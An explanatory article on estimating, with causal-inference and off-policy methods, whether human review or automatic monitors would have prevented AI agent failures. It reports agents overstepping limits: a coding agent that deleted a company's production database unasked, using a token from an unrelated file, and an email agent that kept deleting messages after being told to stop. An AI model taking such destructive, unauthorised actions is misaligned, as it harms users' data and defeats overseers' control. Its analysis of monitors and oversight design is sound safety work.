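# Estimating from deployment logs whether human oversight would have prevented AI agent failures

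## Why "a human would have caught it" is a claim that needs estimating

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, writing and running code, using login keys and calling outside services. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one, and some steps can't be undone. When a step goes wrong, people often say that a human reviewer or an automatic monitor would have stopped it. This may be true, but the agent's log records only what happened, not what would have happened with different oversight. How often oversight would have prevented such failures therefore has to be estimated, using methods from the statistics of cause and effect and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions.

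### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. About thirty hours later, the founder, Jer Crane, described what had happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the software that customers do not use, when it ran into a credential that did not match.

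The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it also allowed the deletion of production volumes. A single command deleted the live data and the backups in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

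Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the command and the token. It adds that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, whereas the API deleted volumes immediately. When Crane wrote, the newest backup he could restore was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data. The same run therefore looked like a permanent loss on the second day and like an outage later.

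The record contains less about oversight. Crane published the command and the agent's explanation of it. No review took place, so neither he nor Railway could publish what a reviewer would have seen or how a reviewer would have answered. Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer during the nine seconds, and that he then began to get text messages because systems were going down. But PocketOS had no step at which the agent had to wait for him.

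If the agent had waited for approval, a careful reviewer might have refused simply because the task called for no deletion. But the volume had the same name in staging and in production, as Aquino reports, and Crane did not know what the token could do. If the agent had asked to delete a staging volume to clear a credential error, a reviewer with Crane's knowledge could well have agreed. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, but this is weak evidence. As Live Science notes, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, so an explanation written afterwards is no record of why the agent acted. It is much easier to be confident that the data would have survived the command if the 48-hour delay, which Railway has since extended to its API, had been in force, whatever a reviewer believed.

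An approval rule can exist and still fail to work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory (404 Media, *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*), told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and do nothing until she approved. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory to cope with a very large inbox. It kept deleting emails despite several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer hosting it.

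### What a log contains

Such cases continue to occur. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A single deletion gives an analyst little to count, but an organisation that uses agents every day accumulates many cases, most of them uneventful, and an analyst can base an estimate on those.

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to final outcome. The *deployment log* records, for many runs, what the agent observed and did, what people or programs decided about oversight, and how the run ended. A *checkpoint* is a point in a run, usually before an irreversible action, at which a person or program could intervene. In the PocketOS run, the obvious checkpoint is after the agent composes the delete command and before it sends it. *Deferral* means handing the pending decision to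 a human at a checkpoint instead of letting the agent act. A *monitor* is an automatic system that watches a run and can raise an alarm.

Cursor's settings, as Tech Dev Notes (2026) described them in June, two months after the deletion, show how these pieces work together. "Run Everything" runs every call the agent makes without prompting the user. "Allowlist" runs actions on a trusted list without approval. "Auto-review" also runs listed calls immediately, but it sends other shell commands to a sandbox, a sealed-off area where they can do little damage, when possible, and passes the remaining calls to a classifier. The classifier is a monitor at a checkpoint, meant to check riskier calls for safety while interrupting the user less often.

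Each setting defines a different *gate*, the part of the system that decides at each checkpoint whether the agent proceeds or a review happens. The full *oversight design* also includes who or what responds to a held call and how that response affects the run. Two companies with the same gate can get different results if one has an experienced engineer answering the prompts and the other has someone who approves everything.

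### Two outcomes for every run

Statisticians treat claims about what would have happened using *potential outcomes*, which Dawid and Musio (2021) explain in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*. One imagines that a subject has an outcome for each treatment it might receive, and that all these outcomes exist before anyone applies a treatment. Applying one treatment reveals its outcome and leaves the others unseen.

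Let Y be the outcome of an agent's run, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Y(1) is the outcome if a reviewer looks at the pending action, and Y(0) is the outcome if nobody does. The effect of review on that run is Y(1) − Y(0). A run can't be both reviewed and not reviewed, so one of the two values is always missing. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

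The two numbers allow four kinds of run. Some runs succeed with or without review, and some fail either way. Review rescues some runs that would otherwise fail and spoils some that would otherwise succeed, for example when a reviewer refuses a harmless step that the task needed. The recovery and disruption rates measure how often review rescues and spoils runs, respectively. An unreviewed run that failed has a Y(0) of 1 and an unknown Y(1), so either review would have rescued it or it would have failed anyway. Saying that a human would have caught the failure puts the run in the rescued group, although both groups leave identical entries in the log.

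An engineer can sometimes restore software to its state before a step and continue with a different action, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. This procedure, called replay, produces a second run with its own chance events, so the second run may not go as the first would have gone with that action.

### Policies and hidden states

A run may pass many checkpoints, and what happens at one changes what the agent meets at the next, so it helps to consider whole rules rather than single interventions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. It can be a fixed allowlist or an engineer's habit of stepping in about half the time when a command looks odd. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the decisions in the log. The *target policy* is the one whose results someone wants to estimate without having run it, such as sending every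 deletion to a human. *Off-policy evaluation* means using data produced by a behaviour policy to estimate how a target policy would perform.

Usually neither the agent nor its reviewer sees the whole situation. The standard model for this is the *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) uses a version in which the environment is, at each step, in a state u that nobody sees directly. An observation z appears with probability P(z | u). The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(u, a), and the environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on u and a. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

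In a simplified version of the PocketOS run, the hidden state u is whether a credential reaches production or only staging. The observation z is the file in which the agent reads the credential, and the file looks the same in both cases. The agent can delete the volume or defer to a human. Deletion does little harm if the credential reaches only staging and a great deal if it reaches production, so the right action depends on u, but the agent sees only z. It could also use a step to look up the credential's permissions, which would give it a new observation without changing the credential.

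The log has the same gap. It records the file and the action but not what the credential gave access to. A reviewer who reads only what the agent read is no better placed to know this, so deferring to that reviewer adds a second opinion but no new information.

### When reviewers go to the worst cases

Sometimes the people who intervened knew more than the log contains. Tennenholtz and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, where the behaviour policy may depend on the hidden state but the policy under evaluation may use only the observed history. For example, an engineer might remember that a certain token gives access to the whole account and step in whenever the agent picks it up, without recording why.

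*Confounding* occurs when a factor influences both the decision to intervene and the outcome, so the difference between reviewed and unreviewed runs reflects that factor as well as the review. Dawid and Musio give the case of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for the patients he considers sicker. Even if the treatments work equally well, the one he gives to the sicker patients will seem worse. Reviewers are in the same position when colleagues call them to the most alarming runs. The following counts are invented, with chance alone deciding which runs within each row got a review.

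| Kind of run | Failures among reviewed runs | Failures among unreviewed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Credential reaches production | 40 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Credential reaches staging only | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All runs | 41 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

When the credential reaches production, review cuts the failure rate from 80% to 50%. When it reaches only staging, review cuts the rate from 10% to 5%. An analyst who has only the bottom row, which combines the two groups, will see that 41% of reviewed runs failed against 24% of the others, and may conclude that reviewers do harm. The combined rate is higher for reviewed runs only because reviewers were mostly assigned to runs with production access, which fail more often.

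The error can also make oversight look more effective than it is. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, a physician tends to prescribe a drug to wealthier patients, who do better whatever they take, so the drug appears to help more than it does. The same would happen with human review if reviewers mostly picked up the simple runs they understand.

If the log distinguishes the two kinds of credential, the analyst can compare cases involving the same kind. In the medical setting, Dawid and Musio require that one know, or be able to assume, how the doctor chose, and have data on the patient characteristics behind the choice. If either is missing, estimating the effect from the data requires a further assumption. An unrecorded factor of this kind is a *hidden confounder*, and in agent logs it will often be a reviewer's hunch.

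### Three questions

The claim that "a human would have caught it" can refer to how an oversight design performs on average, how it would have affected the runs that failed, or whether it would have prevented a particular failure. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

The average effect of review is the easiest to estimate. It is the difference between the expected failure rate over all runs with review, E[Y(1)], and without it, E[Y(0)]. Each rate depends on outcomes under only one condition, so an organisation can estimate both by reviewing a random subset of its runs and leaving the rest unreviewed. Logs without randomisation can sometimes be used too, if the analysis deals with confounding. The average effect is the relevant quantity when deciding whether to adopt an oversight design, because it counts both the failures that reviewers prevent and the successful runs they spoil.

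We want to estimate the share of failed runs that review would have rescued, Pr(Y(1) = 0 | Y(0) = 1), but the average failure rates with and without review do not determine it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 runs fail without review and 10 fail with it. Review may have rescued ten failing runs and spoiled none, or it may have rescued all twenty and spoiled ten of the other eighty. The failure rates are the same either way, but review prevents half of the failures in the first case and all of them in the second. No randomised trial, however large, can distinguish these cases because, as Dawid and Musio point out, no data bear directly on how Y(0) and Y(1) are related in the same subject. Estimating the share requires something more, such as replayed runs or an argument that reviewers hardly ever spoil a success.

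For a given failure, such as the one at PocketOS, lawyers would apply the "but for" test and ask whether the database would have survived if there had been a review. Dawid and Musio illustrate the step from groups to individuals with litigation in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in their own cases. The court was willing to consider the first claim only for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, and found the second unproven for the two women whose cases it examined closely. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) says epidemiologists' testimony is "at best indirect" in its relevance to any individual case, because it concerns the behaviour of groups.

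The same holds for agents. A company might establish that approval prompts prevent half of all destructive deletions and still not know whether Crane would have refused that command if shown it that afternoon. The details matter more here than in an average: what the prompt would have displayed, who would have answered it, and what that person believed about the token. Dawid and Musio argue that even when all these details are known, some ambiguity about what would have happened usually remains, so the data support a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

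## Stating the question: which intervention, on which runs, measured how

A run's outcome "with review", written Y(1) above, is undefined until someone specifies what the review consists of. Medical researchers face the same problem when they define a study's *estimand*, the quantity it sets out to estimate. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, complain that investigators often ask vague questions and then use sophisticated tools to produce precise answers of unclear use. They recommend writing the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer the question, even if nobody will ever run it. The protocol states who is eligible, which treatment strategies the trial compares, what outcome it counts, when follow-up starts and ends, and how it contrasts the results. "Semaglutide therapy" is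 an incomplete description of a strategy because it omits the dose changes and the accepted reasons for stopping the drug, and "human oversight" omits even more.

### What "with oversight" has to specify

An intervention on an agent's run has four parts, and changing any one of them can change the outcome. The *trigger* is the condition that stops the run for a decision. A company might stop the run at every shell command, only at deletions, or only when a monitor raises an alarm.

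The overseer's *information* is what that person or program sees when deciding. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person "in the loop" may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the finished work, and sees something different in each case. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. At PocketOS, a plan to fix a credential mismatch in staging would have looked harmless.

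The *response* is what the overseer does to the run. The overseer can block the action, correct it, take over the task, roll the software back to an earlier state or restart the run. Not every response is possible in every case. In the PocketOS run, an overseer with a stop button and a live view would have had nine seconds to respond. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what the overseer needs, including permission to act, the relevant skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. It also considers the harm that a mistaken intervention could do.

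Finally, the agent may respond to the intervention by accepting a refusal and asking for help, trying another way to reach the same goal, or abandoning a sound approach because someone questioned it.

### Two readings of one deletion

If Cursor had paused before the delete command and asked Crane to approve it, the prompt would have displayed the command, which Abdelwahab reproduces. The command identifies the volume to delete by an ID beginning 3d2c42fb and doesn't mention production. Crane, who had the agent working in staging, might well have approved it and lost the data anyway.

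Now suppose that Railway had held the deletion and asked the account's owner to approve it in a message that the agent could not answer. Crane has since called for a step like this, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email, and he complains that nothing warned him that the volume held production data. If the message had included that warning, he would almost certainly have refused, and the data would have survived the command.

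In both readings, the same person reviews the same deletion command before it runs, but the answers are opposite because the overseer has different information. Refusing the command would still leave the credential mismatch in place, along with the token, which according to Abdelwahab gave access to the whole account. He also remarks that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going. If the response only blocks one command, the agent may use the token to delete the volume another way. Revoking the token would prevent that.

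Epidemiologists have argued over how much of this detail a causal claim needs. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's argument that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined because exercise and liposuction may lower weight equally but affect survival differently. The article objects that this standard would limit epidemiologists to studying interventions instead of the causes of disease. The objection has some force for incident investigations, since an engineer can learn that the token's wide permissions contributed to the loss without comparing remedies. It has little force for the claim that a human would have caught the failure, because that claim is already about an intervention.

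### Which runs, and what counts as failure

The eligible runs should be ones that someone could recognise when the decision falls due, such as all runs in which the agent is about to delete stored data. Let g₀ be the oversight design in force and g₁ the proposed one, and let Y(g) be a run's outcome under design g, with 1 again meaning failure. The average difference between the designs is

E[Y(g₀)] − E[Y(g₁)],

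which is the fall in the failure rate across all eligible runs. The effect on failed runs alone is

r = Pr(Y(g₁) = 0 | Y(g₀) = 1),

the recovery rate, which the two failure rates alone do not determine.

A company cannot apply the new design only to runs that would otherwise fail, because nobody at the checkpoint knows which those are. Hernán and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about groups defined by each person's outcomes under both treatments, which is how one would define "the runs that review would rescue". Nobody can identify the members of such a group in practice, so an effect within it gives little guidance on whom to treat.

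The estimate depends just as much on how failure is defined. If failure means only that data were destroyed, an overseer who blocks every deletion prevents every failure and can hardly cause one. If failure also includes leaving the task unfinished, every needless refusal that stops the job counts against the oversight design. Follow-up also needs an end date, because whether the PocketOS run counts as a permanent loss or an outage depends on the day it is assessed.

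The analyst must also choose between estimating the effect of introducing a rule, which Hernán and colleagues call the *effect of assignment*, and the effect of everyone following it, which they call the *per-protocol effect*. A company that switches on approval prompts gets the effect of assignment with the reviewers it has, including those who approve without reading. The claim that a careful human would have caught the failure is about the per-protocol effect. An analyst cannot estimate that effect just by keeping the reviews in which someone read carefully, because reviewers may read most carefully when a run already looks dangerous.

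### Rescued runs against spoiled runs

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares designs by running an agent on the same tasks with and without an intervention. In one pass, an agent built on the language model Qwen-3-8B answered 100 questions alone and then with a *critic*, a monitor that predicts failure and interrupts the agent. The results for the four possible pairs of outcomes follow.

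| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | A = 35 | C = 7 |
| **Succeeds alone** | B = 11 | D = 47 |

The seven questions in cell C are recoveries, and the eleven in cell B are disruptions. Let N be the number of tasks, F = A + C the number that fail without the intervention, and S = B + D the number that succeed without it. The failure rate is p = F/N, the recovery rate is r = C/F and the disruption rate is d = B/S. The success rate is (B + D)/N without the intervention and (C + D)/N with it, so

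change in success = (C − B)/N = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The last step replaces C with r·F and B with d·S, and then divides by N. The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d/(r + d).

In the table, p is 0.42, r is about 0.17 and d is about 0.19. With these values of r and d, the critic would help only if the agent failed on more than 53% of questions. The agent failed on 42%, and it got four fewer answers right with the critic than without it.

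These rates describe a whole design applied to whole runs, and the value of stepping in at one state can be quite different. An intervention can also affect individual runs even when the overall change is zero. *What's the Harm?* (2022) notes that a treatment with no average effect can still leave a sizable group worse off. In the notation above, that group is the share (1 − p)·d of all runs.

Chance also puts runs into B and C. An agent that attempts the same question twice without any critic may succeed once and fail once. Vasudev and colleagues report that choosing the better of two finished attempts would raise this agent's average success rate on these questions from 57% to 68%. This implies that about 22 questions in 100 succeed on one attempt and fail on the other, about 11 in each direction. Those 11 are more than the seven recoveries in the table and about as many as the eleven disruptions.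 Vasudev and colleagues started both runs from the same random seed, which may remove some of this variation but not necessarily all of it. On average, chance adds equally to B and C, so it inflates both r and d without affecting the net change. An intervention with no effect would have a threshold equal to p.

### What a review of failures leaves out

After an incident, investigators examine the run that failed. If they collect many such runs and ask how often a reviewer would have prevented the failure, they are using only the top row of the table. With enough care they can estimate r from these runs, but not d, because disruptions occur only in runs that would otherwise succeed, and investigators don't examine those. In the Qwen-3-8B example, they would find that the critic rescues one failure in six but miss the eleven correct answers it spoiled. They would estimate the improvement as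 p·r, which is too high by (1 − p)·d whenever the intervention disrupts anything.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this can matter. It describes a debugging tool that takes a failed run, uses a language model to identify where it likely went wrong, edits the plan or an instruction at that point, and resumes the run. On a set of 2,400 mathematics problems, the agents failed 214. The tool produced edits for 141 of these failures, some in more than one place, and 49% of the edited attempts reached the right answer. Starting from failures makes sense for debugging, but the 49% figure does not cover what the same edits would do in live use to the other 2,186 problems, which the agents solved. If the tool rescued 49% of all 214 failures, it would gain about 105 correct answers, but spoiling 4.8% of the successes would cancel that gain. The tool also works from the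 log of a run known to have failed, whereas a reviewer at a checkpoint does not yet know how the run will end.

A second kind of study looks only at runs in which a monitor raised an alarm. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and sends them written guidance when it detects misbehaviour such as repeating the same step. A language model judge rated 90.9% of the 5,194 runs that received guidance once as recovered, which meant that the misbehaviour did not recur in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. But this group favours recoveries because it excludes runs in which the system had to intervene again. Among runs with several interventions, the figure was 79.1%. Neither figure has a comparison group, and the team noticed that some agents had recovered before the guidance arrived.

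Nanda and colleagues also ran a randomised test, switching the system on for half of live traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session. These results are compatible with the 90.9% because they cover all sessions, most of which had no misbehaviour, and measure different outcomes. A company deciding whether to adopt the system would want to know this overall effect, which was a small improvement.

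### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The main experiment by Vasudev and colleagues covers both successful and failed runs. Their critic is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from past runs, labelling each step by whether its run succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen succeeding one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

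In the main tests, the critic intervened when it estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, up to three times in a run. Under *rollback*, the system undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Under *append*, the action stood, but the agent received a message warning that the action might lead to failure and asking it to reconsider. The team tested four variants, combining each response with either the critic's raw probabilities or probabilities adjusted to correct overconfidence.

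Three language models served as agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, GAIA contains assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld contains household tasks in a simulated environment. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two or three passes.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
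|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

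No variant beat the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25.5 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA even with the least harmful variant. GLM-4.7 lost little or nothing on HotPotQA with the same critic. The only clear gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always fails.

According to Vasudev and colleagues, every loss they traced began with an intervention in the first two steps of a run that would have succeeded without it. For example, the Qwen agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* and had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic interrupted, the agent began to search, the search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

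This does not show up in AUROC, which measures only how well the critic ranks cases, not how many alarms it raises at a given threshold. In the pass of 100 questions above, the critic intervened at least three times on 78, although the agent alone failed on only 42. The team tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 for Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, and even the best left the agent three points below its score without a critic. Interrupting at random, at the same rate as the critic, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic.

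Perfect prediction would not have helped much either. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much success on HotPotQA would rise if the critic intervened only in runs that fail without it, which sets d to zero. The gain was 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the agent. Dividing those gains by the failure rates gives a recovery rate of between 11% and 18%. Even when every alarm is correct, then, the number of failures a monitor would have caught can greatly overstate the number it would have prevented.

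### Testing the threshold on a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it, and going ahead only if p is safely above d/(r + d). Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B. It gave p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.82, so the critic should help. The predicted gain is

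0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045,

or about 4.5 points.

Rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot, but this doesn't test the prediction, because the formula only rearranges the counts used to calculate r and d. The larger run of 202 tasks is a better test. The agent failed 94% of the time in that run, more often than in the pilot, and with the pilot's r and d the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points. Rollback gained 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the probabilities used, and the best variant of append gained 2.8, so the prediction from the pilot was right that there would be a gain but greatly overestimated its size.

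The prediction rested on little data, since an agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks gives only about five successes per pass from which to estimate d. It is also sensitive to r, and a recovery rate of 7% instead of 12% would have removed the predicted gain. Vasudev and colleagues treat the 2.8 points as evidence of direction only (p = 0.014), because an experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about four points or more. The evidence for the large losses on the other benchmarks is much stronger. For those benchmarks, the measured success rates are more reliable than the paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions, which imply a gain of nearly seven points for Qwen-3-8B even though its success rate fell.

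It is uncertain how far these results apply to human oversight. The critic was small. The team also trained versions with 14 billion parameters, but these predicted failure no better, and the team did not use them in the intervention tests. The standard warning did not tell the agent what was wrong. When the team replaced it with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B recovered some of its losses under append, but MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

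The experiment also counts every failure equally, although losing a database does far more harm than repeating a job. If a rescue prevents a loss of L and a disruption causes a loss of K, the threshold becomes d·K/(r·L + d·K). With the pilot's rates, the threshold drops from 82% to about 4% when L is one hundred times K, so an intervention that disrupts many routine runs could still be worthwhile before an irreversible deletion.

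No human took part in any of these tests. Each of the critic's false alarms disturbed the run by undoing a step or adding a warning. With a human gate, a reviewer who receives a false alarm can inspect the action and approve it, so the only effect on the run is a delay. A human gate would then disrupt runs mainly through mistaken refusals, which may be much rarer than the critic's false alarms.

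## Checking whether the log can answer the question

Vasudev and colleagues could count rescued and spoiled runs because they ran every task both with and without the critic. A deployment log holds each run only once, either reviewed or unreviewed, so an analyst has to compare different runs. That comparison works only if the log records the circumstances of each review and if the choice to review was close to random for at least some runs. An analyst can check both conditions before estimating anything.

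### What each checkpoint record must hold

| Record at each checkpoint | Why the estimate needs it |
|---|---|
| What the gate saw, including any risk score | The analyst must compare reviewed runs with unreviewed runs that looked the same to the gate |
| What the reviewer saw | The same command can get opposite answers with and without a warning about production data |
| The probability of review | It shows how many similar runs each reviewed run stands for |
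| The gate's decision | A review that the gate ordered may never have taken place |
| The reviewer's action and its timing | Approving, correcting and refusing have different effects, and a late refusal has none |
| Versions of the agent, its tools and the gate | An update can change the failure rate on the same day as it changes who gets reviewed |
| The outcome, measured the same way for every run | Otherwise the comparison picks up differences in checking |

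Current logs contain only part of this information. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent software, Claude Code, records each permission decision with the tool's name, whether the answer was "accept" or "reject", and whether it came from a configuration setting, a script or the user. The records don't include what the permission prompt displayed or how likely the user was to receive one. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, adds that Claude Code exports these records only if the customer turns on the export, and that it removes prompts and tool arguments by default. An analyst could therefore learn that a user accepted a command, but not which volume the command would delete.

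Rules and standards do not ensure that a log can answer the question. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, that calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. It also notes that the EU AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties, and that none of the texts it reviews defines a format for an agent session. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a bare list of actions can't show whether a human was able to intervene, because that depends on whether someone had the authority and time to stop the action. Janssen has designed an experiment in which expert panels would try to answer such questions from different kinds of log, but has not reported results. Even without results, the argument is convincing in a case like PocketOS, where a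 time-stamped delete command would not show whether Crane had any means of stopping it.

The probability of review is most often missing. If a fixed program decides what gets reviewed, an analyst can calculate the probability from the program's code and settings. But when engineers step in because they feel uneasy, the analyst has to estimate it from whatever the log recorded about each run.

To estimate the effect of oversight, a company also needs the same records for runs that caused no incident as for runs that did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, so that investigators can trace an incident's causes. Public collections show how easily runs can be left out. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish them.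 According to *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 sessions, gathering data this way favours successful outcomes because developers have to install a logging tool and commit its records.

### The worked log

The arithmetic in later sections uses the following invented log. A company has logged 10,000 runs of a coding agent. Each run has one checkpoint, before an irreversible action, where the gate labels the run high-risk or low-risk. A run fails if it damages data or leaves its task undone.

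| Risk label | Reviewed runs | Failures among them | Unreviewed runs | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 56 (7.0%) | 800 | 128 (16.0%) |
| Low | 200 | 2 (1.0%) | 8,200 | 164 (2.0%) |
| All runs | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) | 9,000 | 292 (3.2%) |

Reviewed runs fail more often than unreviewed ones overall (5.8% against 3.2%), but less often within each risk label, by nine percentage points among high-risk runs and one among low-risk runs. As in the earlier table of credentials, the overall rates are misleading because most reviews went to high-risk runs.

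Hidden confounders may still distort the differences within each label, because the example log does not record why 800 of the high-risk runs got a review and the other 800 did not.

The low-risk comparison is also imprecise. Two failures in 200 reviewed runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6% for the true failure rate. That range includes the 2% failure rate of the unreviewed runs, so these data alone can't show that reviewing low-risk runs prevents failures.

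Both comparisons also assume that the company looked equally hard for failures everywhere. If it didn't, the estimates can suffer from *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only in patients they select for further testing. Suppose the company's reviewers followed up every run they handled, but the company learned of failures in unreviewed runs only through customer complaints, which covered half of them. The log would then show 64 failures among the 800 unreviewed high-risk runs, or 8%, and the apparent benefit of review would shrink from nine percentage points to one. A company can avoid this by applying the same automatic check to every run after the same delay, or by inspecting a random sample from each group equally closely.

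### Actions that nobody ever reviewed

*Overlap* is the condition that the log contains, for every kind of situation, some cases of the decision under evaluation. Let x be what the log records about a situation, and let a be the decision to review or to let the agent proceed. Let b(a | x) be the probability of that decision under the behaviour policy and π(a | x) its probability under the target policy. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), which calls the condition full support, requires that

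b(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0.

In the worked log, humans reviewed 50% of high-risk runs and about 2.4% of low-risk runs (200 of 8,400). Both shares are above zero, so the condition holds for a rule that reviews every run, though only barely for low-risk runs.

If the 200 low-risk reviews had never happened, the log would only narrow the failure rate under "review everything" to between 1.1% and 85.1%, even if high-risk runs had been chosen for review at random. High-risk runs make up 16% of the total and fail 7% of the time with review, so they contribute 1.1 percentage points. The other 84% of runs could all succeed or all fail with review, because the log would contain no reviewed low-risk runs. The upper figure is implausible, but rejecting it requires information from outside the log. An analyst might assume that review cuts failures by the same proportion in low-risk runs as in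 high-risk ones, but the estimate would then depend on that assumption however many low-risk runs the log contained.

Broad labels can hide a lack of overlap between reviewed and unreviewed actions. The 800 reviewed high-risk runs might include hundreds of software installations and not one deletion of a storage volume. Some product settings, such as Cursor's allowlist, guarantee such a gap because nobody reviews a listed command. Conversely, if a rule sends every deletion to a human, the log has no unreviewed deletions to compare with the reviewed ones.

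One common remedy, *trimming*, drops the situations without overlap and estimates the effect on the rest. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, points out that this usually changes the population the estimate describes, so it doesn't help when the dropped cases are the ones of interest. An organisation worried about its first volume deletion, for example, would gain little from a precise estimate for software installations.

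### What a blocked action would have done

When a reviewer blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty and illustrated it with bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. The missing outcomes are not a random sample, because judges detain the people they consider the greatest risks.

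A company can use its log to test a stricter gate on the actions its reviewers let through, but it can't test a laxer one on the actions they blocked, because a blocked action has no outcome to record. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a lender that had the same problem when it wanted to compare an automatic system with its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but if the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record. Similarly, if reviewers blocked 100 actions and a proposed automatic gate would have allowed 40 of them, anywhere from 0 to 40 of those could have been harmful.

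After a reviewer blocks an action, the agent still either finishes the task or fails. That outcome belongs in the failure rate with review, and the worked log includes it. The log can't show whether the block was necessary, so counting every block as a prevented failure overstates what reviewers achieve. Similar approved actions can help predict what would have happened without the block, but only if the log contains the information the reviewer relied on. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers when decision-makers may see information that isn't recorded. It gives a single figure only by assuming that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing.

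### Random audits

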